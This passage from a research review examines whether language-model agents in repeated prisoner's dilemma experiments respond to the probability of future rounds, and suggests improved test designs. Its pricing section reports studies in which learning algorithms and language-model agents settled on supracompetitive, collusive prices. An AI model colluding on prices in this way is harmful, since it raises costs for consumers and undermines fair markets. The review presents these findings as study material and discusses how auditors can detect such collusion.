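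In single-round games, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected, and the average payoff was 1.10. In repeated games, the average payoff was 1.86 at δ = 0.7, 1.77 at δ = 0.8 and 1.84 at δ = 0.9. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that cooperation in repeated games is insensitive to δ.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems. With these payoffs, the thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3, so all three values of δ lie above both. Agents that calculated correctly could cooperate at about the same rate in all three cases. The confidence in a partner that cooperation requires does fall over this range, from 43% to 11%, so one might still expect some increase. But a test of whether the models respond to future payoffs needs at least one δ below 1/2. (Kang's experiment, described earlier, also used a single continuation probability, so it does not settle the question.)

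The results are harder to reconcile with forward-looking play in a variant where partners changed every round. The models saw how their current partner had acted in earlier rounds, so a good record could bring later benefits. The average payoff fell from 1.54 at δ = 0.7 to 1.32 at δ = 0.9, even though a longer future should make a good record more valuable.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, did cross both thresholds. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5, the instructions from Dal Bó's 2005 experiment with human subjects, where the thresholds are 0.54 and 0.67. Some games ended at random and others after a known number of rounds, but both kinds had the same average length. The table gives the share of cooperative choices over all rounds.

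| Average length | People, known length | People, random length | Models, known length | Models, random length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round (δ = 0) | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 rounds (δ = 0.5) | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 rounds (δ = 0.75) | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

When δ increases from 0.5 to 0.75, human cooperation rises by ten percentage points, but the models' cooperation does not rise. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models respond to whether the game can continue but not to how likely it is to continue.

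The top row casts doubt on the first half of that conclusion. A one-round game is the same as a game with no chance of a second round, and people treat them alike. The models, however, cooperate twice as often when the prompt describes a random ending, even though neither game has a future to respond to. The wording could therefore account for most of the gap between the models' two columns.

The average also hides large differences between models. Claude 3.5 cooperated in at least 98% of choices at every δ, including 0, but in only 38% when the prompt announced a single round. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in more than 9% of choices, even at δ = 0.75, where cooperation is an equilibrium. Cooperation barely changed with δ in either case, but the two patterns need different explanations. The figures for individual models are rough because each model made only 32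 choices in the one-round games.

Models can also respond to δ in opposite directions. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments in which each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. As this chance rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini's probability of resuming cooperation after being exploited fell from 3.4% to 1.7%, and at 75% Gemini always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as the chance rose, and at 75% it always cooperated. Pooling the two models' results could make them look insensitive to δ, although both changed their play a great deal.

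### When nobody tells the agents the horizon

If a prompt doesn't indicate when play will end, the experimenter doesn't know which δ the agent is using. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found this problem in the first version of their study. Seven models played the running game for 15 rounds, with messages. The prompt showed the current round number but gave no information about when play would end.

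The first version compared the models' cooperation with constant defection, the prediction for a game with a known last round. The corrected version drops this comparison because cooperation can be an equilibrium for agents that expect play to continue. The models cooperated in 94.5% of valid choices in the first two rounds and in 89.5% in the last five. People usually cooperate less towards the end of a game when they know its length. The lack of a similarly sharp drop here is weak evidence about the models' foresight, because they could not know that the end was near.

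The audit also found that much of the originally reported decline in cooperation was an error. A limit on response length caused one model, Kimi K2, to return empty answers in 78% of its rounds, and the software recorded each one as a defection. Counting those answers made cooperation appear to fall to 76%. A test of δ is especially prone to this kind of error if longer games produce longer prompts and more failed answers, so experimenters should report failures separately for each δ.

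### Longer memory

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that agents often cooperate less when they remember more. In theory, agents have no reason to do this, because they can ignore old rounds, and a longer memory allows more kinds of punishment and reward. The researchers had seven open models each play copies of themselves in four games for up to 500 rounds. They told the models that there was a 99% chance of another round and asked them to maximise long-term rewards. The number of past rounds visible to the agents ranged from 0 to 80.

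Cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when given two past rounds and 21% when given 80. The continuation probability was 99% throughout, which would be far above both thresholds in the running game. Something other than the value of the future must therefore explain the decline.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history with invented cooperative rounds of the same length, much of the cooperation returned, so the decline in cooperation depends on what the history contains, not just its length. Removing the instruction to reason step by step also often reduced the decline. A plausible explanation is that a single defection stays in the visible history for many rounds, and the models keep reasoning from it.

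Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on reasoning about long-term consequences in a public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the training data. They interpret this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned to cooperate without learning to look ahead. Running the fine-tuned model at δ = 0.4 would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that had learned to weigh the future should mostly defect there.

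### Agents that learn to set prices

In pricing experiments, the discount factor δ is part of the learning rule and need not appear in a prompt. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and co-authors let two simulated firms learn by trial and error. Each firm chose among 15 prices in every round, knew both firms' previous prices, and discounted future profits with δ = 0.95. The firms typically learned to raise their profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

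Calvano and co-authors then tested for punishments by forcing one firm to cut its price for a round. The other firm cut its price too, and both gradually returned to high prices. They also retrained the firms with lower discount factors (δ). The gain fell from over 80% to 16% at δ = 0.35, broadly as theory predicts. At still lower values of δ, it rose slightly, which they attribute to δ also changing how quickly the firms learn under this learning rule.

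Later work showed that high prices do not by themselves indicate concern for the future. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, trained firms that gave future profits no weight (δ = 0). Firms that learned only from the prices they had charged could still end up near the monopoly price, while firms that also worked out what other prices would have earned reached competitive prices. Threats of future punishment cannot deter firms with δ = 0, so the first group's high prices were a product of the learning method.

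In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) replaced these learners with language models, which also settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the instructions substantially changed how high the prices were. An auditor of pricing agents can therefore learn more from the forced price cut than from the price level, and still more from retraining the agents at several discount factors, if the auditor can access the training process.

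### Why an agent might ignore δ

If a well-designed test finds the same level of cooperation at δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.9, several explanations remain, and each suggests a further experiment.

The agent may be imitating what it has read. Textbooks usually use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a model may have learned to respond to them with cooperation or tit for tat. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training data. One test is to increase the payoff of mutual defection from 1 to 2, which raises the thresholds from 1/2 and 3/5 to 2/3 and 4/5. At δ = 0.65, a forward-looking agent should then stop cooperating, while an agent that recognises the game but does not calculate would probably continue. Unfamiliar payoffs and a new cover story also make imitation harder.

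The wording of the prompt may also matter more than everything else. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds with the running game's payoffs. Every version of the prompt described the agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, but the format varied. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph, while DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation rate changed by only about one point. The effect on GPT-5.2 is nearly twice the effect of δ among experienced people. A test with a single prompt may therefore find no response to δ only because the wording has already pushed cooperation close to 0% or 100%. Experimenters should test every δ value under several wordings and compare the slopes.

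Agents may also cooperate because training made them nice. This could explain Claude 3.5's perfect cooperation at δ = 0, except that a model that was simply nice would also have cooperated when the prompt announced a single round. A more direct test is to tell the agent that its partner will cooperate whatever happens. The agent then gains 2 in every round by defecting, whatever the value of δ, so if it keeps cooperating, it is not maximising its own payoff.

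An agent may also care about the future but expect its partner to defect. Defection is then its best reply at every δ, and the test cannot distinguish it from an agent that ignores the future. A scripted partner solves this problem. If the agent knows that its partner plays grim, the upper threshold no longer matters and the agent should switch from defection to cooperation at exactly 1/2. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people who played against scripted robots, separated two kinds of departure from the best strategy. Cognitive ability predicted how many errors people made, while other personal traits predicted a persistent bias towards cooperation. In a test of language models, errors would appear on both sides of the threshold, whereas a bias towards cooperation would appear only below it.

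Finally, the agent may lack experience. People hardly respond to δ in their first game either, and in *CoopEval* the models start each game without a record of earlier ones, so insensitivity in such a test does not show that language models differ from people. An experimenter could give the agent logs of 15 earlier games at the same δ, including the partners' actions and the payoffs, and see whether the slope becomes steeper. Such a test would also be closer to deployment, where owners can tune their agents on past interactions.
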